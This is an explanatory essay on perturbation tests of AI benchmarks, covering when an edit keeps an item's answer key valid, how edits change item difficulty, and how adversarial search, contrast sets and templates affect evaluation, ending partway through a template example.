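# Label-preserving perturbations of benchmark items and how to check that they keep the task the same

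## What a perturbation test assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which researchers compare AI models. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, describe its parts as a task format, a dataset of correct input-output pairs and a metric. Each pair is called an item. It consists of an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and a key, which is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, most authors call the key a label. Accuracy, the most common metric, is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key.

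A perturbation is a rule or program that edits an item's input to make a variant, for example by swapping two letters, replacing a word with a synonym, changing the name of a city or blurring a photograph. The evaluator runs the model on the variant, scores its output against the original answer key and compares the result with the model's result on the original item. Reusing the key saves the money it would take to work out a new answer, but it is justified only if the edit was label-preserving, meaning that the original key is still the correct answer for the task.

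A classifier has to decide whether a reviewer liked a film from the review "Great character interaction." It answers "positive", which matches the answer key. A program then replaces "Great" with "Gargantuan", and the classifier switches to "negative". The new answer is an error under the original key. If the classifier originally got 90 of 100 reviews right, this error lowers its accuracy from 90% to 89%.

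The example comes from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), who reported it in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. It was produced by TextFooler, a 2019 program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier fails. The classifier here was BERT, a language model of that period. It is hard to say whether BERT made a mistake, because "gargantuan" could pass for clumsy praise or could leave the reviewer's opinion open. Another of their examples is easier to judge. The original review praised a "riveting" film and a "romantic ride", while the edited one describes something "baffling" and a "sappy motorbike". BERT's answer of "negative" is probably the better reading of the new text, but it still counts as wrong under the original label.

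### The argument from a wrong answer to a fault

Spelled out, the reasoning behind a perturbation test goes like this:

1. The edit left the correct answer alone.
2. The edit left the difficulty of the item alone.
3. The variant is an input that somebody cares about.
4. The model's answer changed from right to wrong.
5. Therefore the model relied on something irrelevant to the task.

Only the change of answer is something the evaluator observes. The rest of the support comes from beliefs about the edit.

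Suppose a model gives the answer *f*(*x*) to an input *x*, the correct answer is *g*(*x*), and *x*′ is the edited input. The evaluator knows *g*(*x*) from the answer key and observes that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *g*(*x*). To conclude that the model got the edited item wrong, or *f*(*x*′) ≠ *g*(*x*′), the evaluator also needs *g*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*), and the model's output has no bearing on whether that holds. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) calls this the label-preserving assumption and cites evidence that a significant portion of perturbed text violates it.

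The assumption can fail in two ways. An edit may make a different answer correct, as with the sappy motorbike, in which case the edit is label-changing. Or it may leave the item with no single correct answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a misspelling rule that turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Either way, the result is an invalid item, meaning a perturbed item whose original key is no longer the single correct answer. A perturbation's validity rate is the share of its outputs that are valid under a stated test.

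Sometimes an item's answer key is wrong before the item is perturbed. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) perturbs multiple-choice questions in a way that should make the correct option obvious, then flags the questions that models still get wrong. The causes it lists include ambiguous questions, faulty keys, damage from preprocessing and limits of the perturbation itself. Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task. Rotating a photograph of a cat doesn't change its object label, but it may change its aesthetic rating. In a survey of over 50 people for *Brain-Inspired Deep Networks for Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2016), mirror reflection scored 0.99 for leaving a photograph's aesthetic rating intact, while rotation scored only 0.26.

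An edit can keep the correct answer the same and still change how hard an item is. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model substitute synonyms in the items of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. One question concerns Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the rewrite changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The new option is still correct, but a psychology student who had learned the theory as the "hierarchy of needs" would now have to recognise it under an unfamiliar name. If students also lose marks on the new version, a drop in a model's score is poor evidence that the model is unusually sensitive to changes in wording. Edits can also make an item easier, for instance by replacing a rare word with a common one, and this can hide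 a real weakness.

A perturbation test also assumes that the model's behavior on the variant matters. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) distinguishes validity, which means that the original class label is preserved, from naturalness, which concerns whether people suspect that a computer has altered the text. "Gargantuan character interaction" may or may not be valid, but it is certainly odd, and few reviewers would write it. How much the oddness matters depends on the use. A filter for abusive messages has to handle mangled text, because people mangle it on purpose to get past the filter. But if the goal is to measure how well a model understands ordinary reviews, a failure on a sentence nobody would write is of little use.

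Even an observed change of answer is less reliable than it looks, because the evaluator sees a score that software has computed from the model's output. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own perturbation tests of two small open models on five safety benchmarks and found faults that could hide a real change or produce a false one. One perturbation was meant to change the style of the option labels, but it wrote to a data field that the scoring code never read. On two of the benchmarks, every "perturbed" prompt was therefore identical to the original, and a model would have looked perfectly stable. Elsewhere, a pattern-matching script that extracted answers from free text could parse only 44% of one model's responses to a benchmark, and the code counted the rest as incorrect. With such a script, an edit that changes only the style of a response can lower the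 score while the answer stays the same.

A failure may also be due to chance, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 failures and ran each nine more times. About 62% failed in more than half of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They had also judged a sample of failures by hand. In that sample, 46% of the failures caused by the edit itself occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by the model. Repeating runs therefore filters out random failures but not those caused by invalid items, which are if anything more reproducible than the model's real failures.

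Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is weak for a single item. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and if it guesses again on the variant, it will then be wrong three times in four, even if the wording has no effect. Only a pattern over many items supports a claim about what the model relies on. A stable answer can also be incorrect. In roughly 27% of the comparisons that Cho and colleagues ran, the model passed the consistency check despite answering the original wrongly.

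### Blind edits and adversarial search

How the evaluator picks the edits makes a large difference. A blind edit is one that a rule applies without regard to the model's answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the CheckList testing tool, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced place names in tweets about airlines, such as San Jose with Denver, and counted how often a sentiment classifier changed its prediction. Google's commercial classifier at the time changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. That figure estimates how often the classifier fails under this kind of edit, and any invalid edits are included in whatever proportion the rule produces them.

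Adversarial search means trying many candidate edits and choosing those that make a particular model fail. Morris and colleagues define it by a goal and a set of constraints. The program starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and looks for an edited version that meets the goal, usually a wrong classification, while satisfying every constraint, such as preserving the meaning or keeping the grammar intact. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who tried to fool a classifier by hand succeeded about half the time and needed 10.9 queries to the model on average, while some automated attacks need thousands.

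The more candidate edits the program tries, the more likely it is that at least one is invalid. If one candidate in twenty is invalid and the program tries ten independent candidates on each review, the chance that at least one is invalid is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty candidates it is 92%. A classifier that judged sentiment perfectly would change its answer only when a candidate had really turned the review negative, but the program would still record that as a successful attack. A flawless model would therefore have a measurable failure rate, made up entirely of invalid items. The constraints are meant to exclude such candidates, so the result is only as reliable as the constraints. For the same reason, a validity rate measured on blind edits does not carry over to the same kind of edit under search.

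A blind test estimates how often a model fails under a given kind of edit, while a search checks whether a failing edit exists within the constraints. A company worried about people probing its spam filter needs the search. The blind test is the more natural choice for supporting a claim about how a model handles ordinary variation in language.

### Where the method comes from

Its oldest source is software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs whose output is hard to check. If a program returns the shortest route between two points in a large network, it may be impractical to confirm that no shorter route exists. The tester can instead run the program again with the start and destination swapped. The distance should be the same, and if it differs, the program has a bug. The tester only has to know how the two outputs should be related, not what the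 correct answer is. In Cho and colleagues' notation, a metamorphic relation has the form *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), which means that if the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ, the outputs should satisfy *R*ₒ. For a benchmark, *R*ᵢ might be "the second text paraphrases the first" and *R*ₒ "the answers are the same".

Chen and colleagues warn that their example does not work for a directed network, such as one with one-way streets, where the way back may be longer than the way there. A relation can be sound in general but false for a particular input, and *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) describes automatically separating such cases from real faults as an open problem. The problem rarely arises in mathematics. The square of −*x* equals the square of *x*, and a program can negate a number exactly, so any violation is a bug. "Paraphrase this sentence" is more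 like a guideline, which different people and programs will follow differently. When Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three language models, 18% of the comparisons violated the relation. They inspected 967 violations and found that 62% were real faults. The edit itself was the most common cause of the false alarms.

Still, the method is useful in practice. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) notes that a single relation can generate millions of tests without any hand-written answers. It suggests rerunning the same suite whenever a model or prompt changes and watching for drift in the failure rate. A steady rate of false alarms does limited harm when the suite is used this way, but it does more harm when someone treats the failure rate itself as a measure of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues brought the approach into language processing as invariance tests, which apply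 label-preserving edits and expect the same prediction. They paired these with directional tests, where the expected change is known. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

The phrase "label-preserving" comes from computer vision, where it described changes to training data. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton enlarged their training set by a factor of 2,048 by cutting random patches out of each photograph and mirroring them. They also shifted the colours. This practice, called data augmentation, can tolerate some mistakes because one mislabelled patch among millions has little influence on the trained network. Mistakes matter more in a test, where each bad item directly affects the score.

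Adversarial examples came shortly afterwards. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to produce such changes. For images, the label-preserving assumption needed little justification, because a change that people cannot see does not alter the correct answer. Researchers also applied the method to text, where this reasoning fails because a reader can see every changed word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) makes the same contrast, noting that a slight edit to a sentence can completely change its true label.

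### Small gaps between current models

Researchers routinely draw this inference. Kostić and colleagues tested 23 language models on their rewritten MMLU items and found that synonym substitution lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average. They concluded that the models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. The three best scores on the original items were 86.1%, 85.5% and 84.9%, so each model is 0.6 points, or six items in a thousand, ahead of the next. If even one rewritten item in a hundred is invalid, there are more invalid items than the number separating these models. The MMLU ranking hardly changed, and invalid items may lower every model's score by about the same amount, but they could still affect the size of the average drop.

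Some evaluators do count their bad items. *FaithformBench* (2026) deliberately changes labels by turning valid steps of mathematical reasoning into invalid ones. A panel of language models judged that 2.2% of its 12,784 edits had failed, and excluding those changed no value of the main metric by more than 0.01. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of their rewritten items. The three leading models in their test lost between 8.8 and 9.7 points, and readers can't tell from the published figures how much of that loss is due to the models and how much to rewrites like "Ladder of necessities".

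## When an edit keeps the correct answer, and why that depends on the task

Whether an edit keeps the correct answer depends on what the question asks, so nobody can tell if it is safe by looking at the edit alone. Changing "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities" keeps the option correct if the question asks which theory Maslow proposed, but makes it wrong if the question asks what Maslow called the theory.

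With *g*(*x*) again as the correct answer to an input *x*, an edit *T* preserves the label of *x* when

*g*(*T*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*).

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They call a change that meets the condition a nuisance perturbation and one that breaks it a semantic perturbation. In this literature, *g* is often called an oracle, meaning an ideal judge who always knows the right answer. In practice, a panel of people usually fills this role. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) sorts the images close to a given image into "oracle-invariant" and "oracle-sensitive" ones, regardless of how any particular model classifies them.

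Some edited inputs, like the question about the "apitpul" of Chile, have no correct answer. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) lets its oracle reject such inputs, such as a mushroom risotto recipe submitted to a film review classifier. A subtler case appears in *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to edit school arithmetic problems. One problem was to work out how many blue birds were sitting in some trees. The edit replaced one "blue" with the invented word "sprat", and the problem no longer has an answer because nobody knows whether sprat birds are blue. The condition fails here too, because *g*(*x*) was a number and *g*(*T*(*x*)) is not.

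### Why checking the meaning is not enough

Many programs that edit text check that the meaning stays the same, in the hope that the correct answer will too. This check is enough only if the correct answer depends only on meaning, which is roughly true for sentiment and topic but false for any task about the form of a text, such as judging its grammar or identifying its dialect. Morris and colleagues give the example of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve the meaning, but it can change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern.

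An edit can also change the meaning of a text without changing the correct answer. If a program changes "the movie was good" to "the movie was not good", the opinion is reversed, but a topic classifier should still label the sentence as film. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from a task that does depend on meaning. One text says that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, which supports the conclusion that we should have some outdoor activities. It still supports that conclusion if "great" becomes "bad", because the support comes from the second half of the sentence. Such cases are bound to be common, since a task with two labels sorts an enormous number of meanings into two groups, and many changes of meaning must stay within a group.

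Otmakhova and colleagues measured how often edits change the label by having annotators label the edited items without seeing the original labels. Adding a negation changed the label of 53% of sentences from film reviews and 49% of items that ask which of two people a pronoun refers to. Swapping two people in a sentence, such as changing "Bob sued Bill" to "Bill sued Bob", changed the label of 82% of the pronoun items. In a task about spotting contradictions in a dialogue, the same swap changed only 33% of labels. An evaluator who negates film-review sentences and keeps the original labels will therefore have the wrong label about half the time. Switching every label between positive and negative would be wrong almost as often, so someone has to check the items.

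### One sentence in five tasks

The correct answer for the sentence "I loved the dog in this film" depends on the task. It is "positive" for sentiment, "film" for topic and "acceptable" for grammaticality. In an entailment task, where the model decides whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another, the second sentence could be "The writer liked a dog", and the answer would be "entailed". In question answering, the question could be "What did the writer love?", and the answer would be "the dog".

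| Edit | Sentiment | Topic | Entailment | Grammaticality | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "I adored the dog in this film." | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Negation: "I did not love the dog in this film." | Probably changes | Kept | Changes | Kept | No answer left |
| More general noun: "I loved the animal in this film." | Kept | Kept | Changes | Kept | Changes to "the animal" |
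| Tense: "I will love the dog in this film." | Probably kept | Kept | Changes | Kept | No answer left |
| Spelling error: "I lovd the dog in this film." | Kept | Kept | Kept | Depends on whether spelling counts | Kept |

The entries apply to this sentence, not to every sentence in the same task. Replacing "loved" with "adored" keeps the sentence grammatical, but "doted" is also close in meaning, and "I doted the dog" is unacceptable English. An edit can also make an unacceptable sentence acceptable. "The dogs was loud" has the key "unacceptable", but changing it to the future tense gives "The dogs will be loud", which is acceptable. In question answering, misspelling "loved" is harmless, but misspelling "dog" may cause a problem if the scoring requires the model to copy the answer from the text.

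### Why "animal" can replace "dog" in one place and not in another

The entailment column needs more care because the same swap can keep the correct answer or change it. An entailment item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise guarantees the hypothesis.

"A dog is asleep" guarantees "An animal is asleep". Adding "no" reverses the direction. "No animal is asleep" guarantees "No dog is asleep", but not the other way around, because a cat may be asleep. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) has the same pattern with verbs, where "dance" entails "move" but "not move" entails "not dance". Linguists call a word's position upward entailing if replacing the word with a more general one gives a sentence that follows from the original, and downward entailing if replacing it with a more specific one does.

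Write *P* for the premise, *H* for the hypothesis and ⊨ for "guarantees". An entailed item has *P* ⊨ *H*. If an edit turns the premise into *P*′ and *P*′ ⊨ *P*, then *P*′ ⊨ *P* ⊨ *H*, so the item is still entailed. If the edit turns the hypothesis into *H*′, the item is still entailed when *H* ⊨ *H*′. In other words, a program may strengthen the premise or weaken the hypothesis. Replacing "dog" with "animal" weakens a sentence in an upward position and strengthens it in a downward one, which gives four cases:

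| Edited sentence and position | Premise | Hypothesis | Still entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise, upward | "An animal is asleep on the sofa" (was "A dog") | "A dog is asleep" | No, it may be a cat |
| Hypothesis, upward | "A dog is asleep on the sofa" | "An animal is asleep" (was "A dog") | Yes |
| Premise, downward | "No animal is in the house" (was "No dog") | "No dog is in the kitchen" | Yes |
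| Hypothesis, downward | "No dog is in the house" | "No animal is in the kitchen" (was "No dog") | No, there may be a cat |

*HELP* (2019) explains that the direction depends on the determiner and the structure of the sentence, so searching for "no" and "not" isn't enough to find it. "Some" makes both its noun and the verb phrase upward. "Every" makes its noun downward and the verb phrase upward, so in "Every dog chased a cat" a program could generalise "cat" but not "dog". *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) notes that a second negation reverses the direction again, so "dog" is upward in "It is not true that no dog is in the house". In "Exactly two dogs are asleep", replacing "dogs" with either a broader or a narrower noun can change the answer.

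Whether an edit is safe depends on the key as well as the direction. "No dog is in the house" contradicts "A dog is in the kitchen", but generalising the hypothesis to "An animal is in the kitchen" removes the contradiction. The same kind of edit was safe in the second row of the table, where the key was "entailed". A program that swaps nouns in an entailment benchmark therefore has to account for which sentence it is editing, the direction of the position and the key. Exact synonyms avoid the problem, but many listed synonyms are slightly broader or narrower than the word they replace.

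### Edits made to change the answer

A classifier that calls every review positive will pass any stability test made up entirely of label-preserving edits, because its answer never changes. Catching it requires edits that change the correct answer, to check whether the classifier's answer changes to match.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed doing this by hand. A contrast set is a small group of items close to an original test item, most of them with a different correct answer. In one benchmark, the model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour face to face, and changing the dogs to cats or "two" to "three" makes it false. A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers every item in the set correctly, including the original.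 The always-positive classifier would score close to zero on consistency.

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because adversarial examples are meant to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. They also kept models out of the editing, so that the sets would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. Contrast sets take more work than label-preserving edits. Researchers who knew the datasets well wrote the edits and the new correct answers, usually in one to three minutes per item, though sentence-parsing items took fifteen.

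They did this for ten datasets, and the models of the day did worse on all of them. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a strong model fell from 79.9 to 54.2 points and answered every item correctly in only 39% of the sets. On film reviews, BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The edited items might have been harder or badly made, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using edits that other people had written. Their score on film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a test of tracking who is who in a passage, their score dropped 6.8 points and the model's dropped 15.1. Much of the model's loss on Quoref may therefore come from the items, while almost none of BERT's loss on film reviews does. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can only expose faults, because a model that passes may still fail on a neighbouring item that nobody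 wrote.

### When the answer changes and the model stays put

Jacobsen and colleagues gave a name to the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input *x*\* for which

*g*(*x*\*) ≠ *g*(*x*) but *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*).

Researchers built an image classifier that could be run backwards, from its internal values to a picture. Some of those values determined the classifier's answer, and the rest had no effect on it. The researchers combined the values that determined the answer for one image with the remaining values from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first image.

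Changing a single word in a text can change the correct answer. Chen, Ji and Evans tested a model that classifies whether two questions ask the same thing. The model correctly matched a question about the difference between analog and digital systems with another version of that question. When they changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of the two, the model still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence. They call such examples obstinate and ordinary adversarial examples fickle.

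Later language models also make this error. Otmakhova and colleagues edited arithmetic problems, including one about a class of 12 boys and 12 girls. A third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity, and the question is how many students are not, which is 17. If a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on varsity, the answer is 7, and a model that still answers 17 has missed the edit. With the answer keys corrected, negating a problem changed whether GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, answered correctly in 7% of cases. No other edit did so in more than 4%. The figure for negation was 15% for the older GPT-4o. These counts include problems that a model got right only after the edit. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the failures to memorisation, which is plausible for such a widely copied benchmark, but they did not test this separately.

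A perturbation test that reuses the original answer key cannot detect this error. If an edit changes the correct answer and nobody notices, the test marks the error as correct.

### Whether training for stability causes the error

Developers often train a model on edited items with their original labels, to make it less sensitive to such edits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can make the model too insensitive, so that it keeps its answer even when an edit changes the correct one. This kind of training requires the model to give the same answer to every input within a distance *ε* of a training item, under a chosen measure of distance. Let *ε*\* be the distance from the item to the nearest input with a different correct label. If *ε* is larger than *ε*\*, the training teaches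 the model a wrong answer. If *ε* is smaller, the model may still fail on inputs beyond *ε* that have the original label.

One value of *ε* could avoid both faults only if every input with the same label were closer to the item than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure with this property is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had it could classify a new input perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The measures in use are far from having this property. For images, the same amount of pixel change can add invisible noise or replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. For words, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that "good" and "bad" often lie close together in the numerical representations that programs use to find substitutes.

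One classifier of handwritten digits came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at 87% or more as long as pixel changes were within a stated limit. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits within that limit and had people label them. The classifier agreed with the original labels on 96% of the altered digits and with the people's labels on 63%. The proof is still correct, because it covers only accuracy measured against the original labels.

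Chen, Ji and Evans found a similar pattern in text. They trained BERT on entailment items with random synonym substitutions and then attacked it, once with synonyms and once with antonyms. Compared with normal training, the synonym training lowered the synonym attack's success rate from 36.6% to 10.6% but raised the antonym attack's from 57.5% to 63.3%. They assumed that an antonym changes the label, but their own weather example shows that it doesn't always, so some of the "errors" will be correct answers. That is less likely to explain the rise, because both versions of the model faced the same kind of attack. When they used negation instead of antonyms, they found no significant trade-off on this task, though they did on a question-matching task.

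Training only on edits that preserve the label may not fix the problem, because models seem to become stable beyond the range of edits they were trained on. A perfect classifier would be stable under every label-preserving edit, so teaching that stability teaches nothing false. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained against very small pixel changes, well below the usual limits, did worse on altered digits than a model with no such training.

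Another response is to train on both kinds of edit. Chen, Ji and Evans trained BERT to represent synonym variants as similar to the original and antonym variants as different from it. In their better version, the antonym attack succeeded on 34.3% of items and the synonym attack on 25.7%, both lower than after normal training. However, the model kept less than half of the protection against synonym attacks that training on synonyms alone had provided. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, 2022) reports preliminary gains against both errors with a related method for images. The trade-off therefore seems to come from training on only one kind of edit, and a developer can reduce it by adding the other.

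Someone still has to supply the right labels for the second kind. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained a digit classifier on 500 altered digits. Its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when the labels came from the generating program, but was 95.0% when a majority of ten people chose them.

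### Items whose label was never settled

So far *g*(*x*) has been a single answer that any competent person would give. This is nearly true for handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues showed 100 unaltered digits to 40 annotators, and 98 of the digits got the same label from everyone who saw them. Answers to language tasks are less clear-cut. On ROPES, a reading test about cause and effect, the people Gardner and colleagues tested matched the answer key on only 76% of the original items. Some of the mismatches will be slips, and others will come from questions with more than one defensible answer.

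The review "A dog gave the best performance in this film" may be praise for the dog or an insult to the cast. Suppose six readers out of ten take it as negative, and only four do after "best" is changed to "finest". The majority label has changed, although the count moved by only two votes. Suppose another edit takes a different review from ten positive votes to six, which moves four votes but leaves the majority label the same. An evaluator who compares majority labels will reject the first edit and accept the second, while one who compares vote shares will prefer the first. An evaluator who accepts any reading with substantial support will say that the dog review had the same two correct answers before and after the edit, and so was never fit for a test that allows only one correct answer per item.

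Majority labels can also change by chance. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of calling a review positive, two separate panels of five will reach different majority labels about 43% of the time, even if the review is unedited. With a 95% chance, the figure is about 0.2%. An evaluator who compares old labels with new ones can therefore blame an edit for disagreement that would have occurred without it. Otmakhova and colleagues reduce the problem by offering annotators "Neutral" or "Not sure" and dropping the items for which they choose it. The remaining items are cleaner, but they no longer represent the benchmark because the doubtful ones are gone. An evaluator who wants to keep the doubtful items can also give the unedited originals to a second panel, and count against the edit only the label changes in excess of those found for the originals.

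## Same answer, different difficulty: templates and equivalent problems

The products 73 × 27 and LXXIII × XXVII both equal 1,971, but few people could multiply the Roman numerals without converting them. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, use this example to show that two versions of a problem can have the same formal structure but differ greatly in difficulty. Annotators who check only whether the answer key is still correct would pass both versions.

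### One puzzle in three stories

Psychologists have studied this effect mostly with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and three disks of different sizes. The solver has to get the disks from one arrangement to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Two other versions are about monsters holding globes. In one, the monsters pass globes of different sizes to each other. In the other, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, print the rules of both monster versions, which match the rules for the disks as follows:

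| | Disks and pegs | Passing globes | Changing globes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver moves | A disk | A globe | A monster, by changing its globe |
| Where it can go | Three pegs | Three monsters | Three globe sizes |
| It is stuck if | A smaller disk is on top of it | Its monster also holds a larger globe | A larger monster has a globe of the same size |
| It may not go to | A peg with a smaller disk | A monster with a larger globe | The globe size of a larger monster |

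Puzzles that match in this way are called isomorphs. Every arrangement and every legal move in one version has a counterpart in the others, so anyone with a solution to one could translate it into a solution to the others.

Hayes and Simon found in the 1970s that people took about twice as long to solve the version where globes are changed as the one where they are passed. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, timed people on a wider set of isomorphs. The version with disks and pegs was the easiest, taking 1.83 minutes on average, and the hardest took 29.39 minutes, 16 times as long. Isomorphs have the same number of possible moves and the same shortest solution length, so these can't explain the gap.

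The researchers also flashed single moves at people and timed how long they took to judge whether each was legal. People compared two globes fairly quickly when the same monster held both, and more slowly when different monsters held them. The comparison was harder still when they first had to imagine a globe at a new size. These delays were too small to account for half an hour, and Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the rest to planning. People began with a long run of slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished quickly, at a similar speed in every version. Harder rules take up more working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once, and so delay the point at which planning becomes possible.

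Changing a puzzle's story sometimes leaves its difficulty unchanged. When psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, solution times stayed the same. In *What's the Problem?*, people did as well on a version of the Tower of Hanoi about exchanging clothes as on the standard one, but worse on a version about an unfamiliar tea ceremony. These results would be hard to predict from the wording alone.

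Difficulty also depends on who is solving the problem and with what tools. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) had some students solve the changing-globes version on a computer, where they could try moves by clicking, and others solve it with pencil and paper. The computer halved the solution time, but on the disks and pegs the students with the computer were slower. The pencil-and-paper group of only six people averaged 42 minutes on the changing globes, compared with 14 minutes for a similar group in the 1985 study.

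### What a small shift in difficulty does to a score

Questions that stay in use for years leak, so test developers in education write item models, which are questions with blanks, and have a program fill in the blanks to produce many clones. They hope the clones are equally hard, but they check by trying them out on test takers and estimating each clone's difficulty from the responses. If there are too many clones to try out, they can test a few from each item model and estimate the average difficulty of that model's clones and how much their difficulty varies.

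The simplest formula for this is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*, on the same scale:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with a difficulty of 0, and a perturbation raises the difficulty of every item to 0.3 without changing any key. Three test takers of fixed ability would then have these expected scores:

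| Ability | Original items | Perturbed items | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 0.6 |

No test taker in this table has become less able or is unusually sensitive to wording. But an evaluator who saw only the scores might report that rewording lowers most test takers' scores by six or seven points and that the strongest test taker is robust to it.

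When evaluators reword benchmarks, they tend to find that scores fall but the ranking of models stays the same. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase the questions of six benchmarks and tested 34 models on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse than on the original wording and one did better, while the rankings on all six benchmarks barely changed. They conclude that the models struggle with linguistic variability. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if paraphrasing had made the questions slightly harder for all the models.

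Lunardi and colleagues assume that their paraphrases leave the difficulty unchanged, and they use the models' answers as evidence that the paraphrases are sound. They report that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew, but adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, even if the paraphrase changes the question. They also report that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This suggests that the paraphrases are about equally hard, but it doesn't show that they are as hard as the originals.

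The Rasch formula also matters for how evaluators summarise a drop in accuracy. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, edited 100 school arithmetic problems at up to five levels of severity, mostly keeping the answer the same. A model "collapses" at the lowest level where its accuracy is below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems. This relative threshold is meant to allow comparison between models of different ability, but under the Rasch formula it favours strong ones. If all the items are equally hard, a model that starts at 95% collapses only after the difficulty has risen by about 1.8, while one that starts at 60% collapses after a rise of about 0.5. Golsefid found that the stronger models coped well with rewording, typos and changes of format, and some of that advantage could come from the threshold.

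The Rasch model simplifies by assuming that an item is equally difficult for everyone. An edit may make an item harder for language models but not for people, or the reverse. Test developers call this differential item functioning, and it is close to what a perturbation test is meant to detect. Detecting it requires scores from both groups.

### How templates work and how they fail

A template is the benchmark equivalent of an item model. It changes the numbers in a problem, so the original key no longer applies and a program has to compute a new one. Take this problem, whose answer is 17:

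"Maya has 24 stickers. She gives half of them to a friend and then buys 5 more. How many does she have now?"

1. The author chooses the slots, which here are the name, the object, the starting number *n*, the fraction 1/*k* and the number bought *m*.
2. The author sets constraints on the values. For example, *n* must be a multiple of *k* between 12 and 60, and *k* must be 2, 3 or 4.
3. The author writes a formula for the key, which is *n* − *n*/*k* + *m*.
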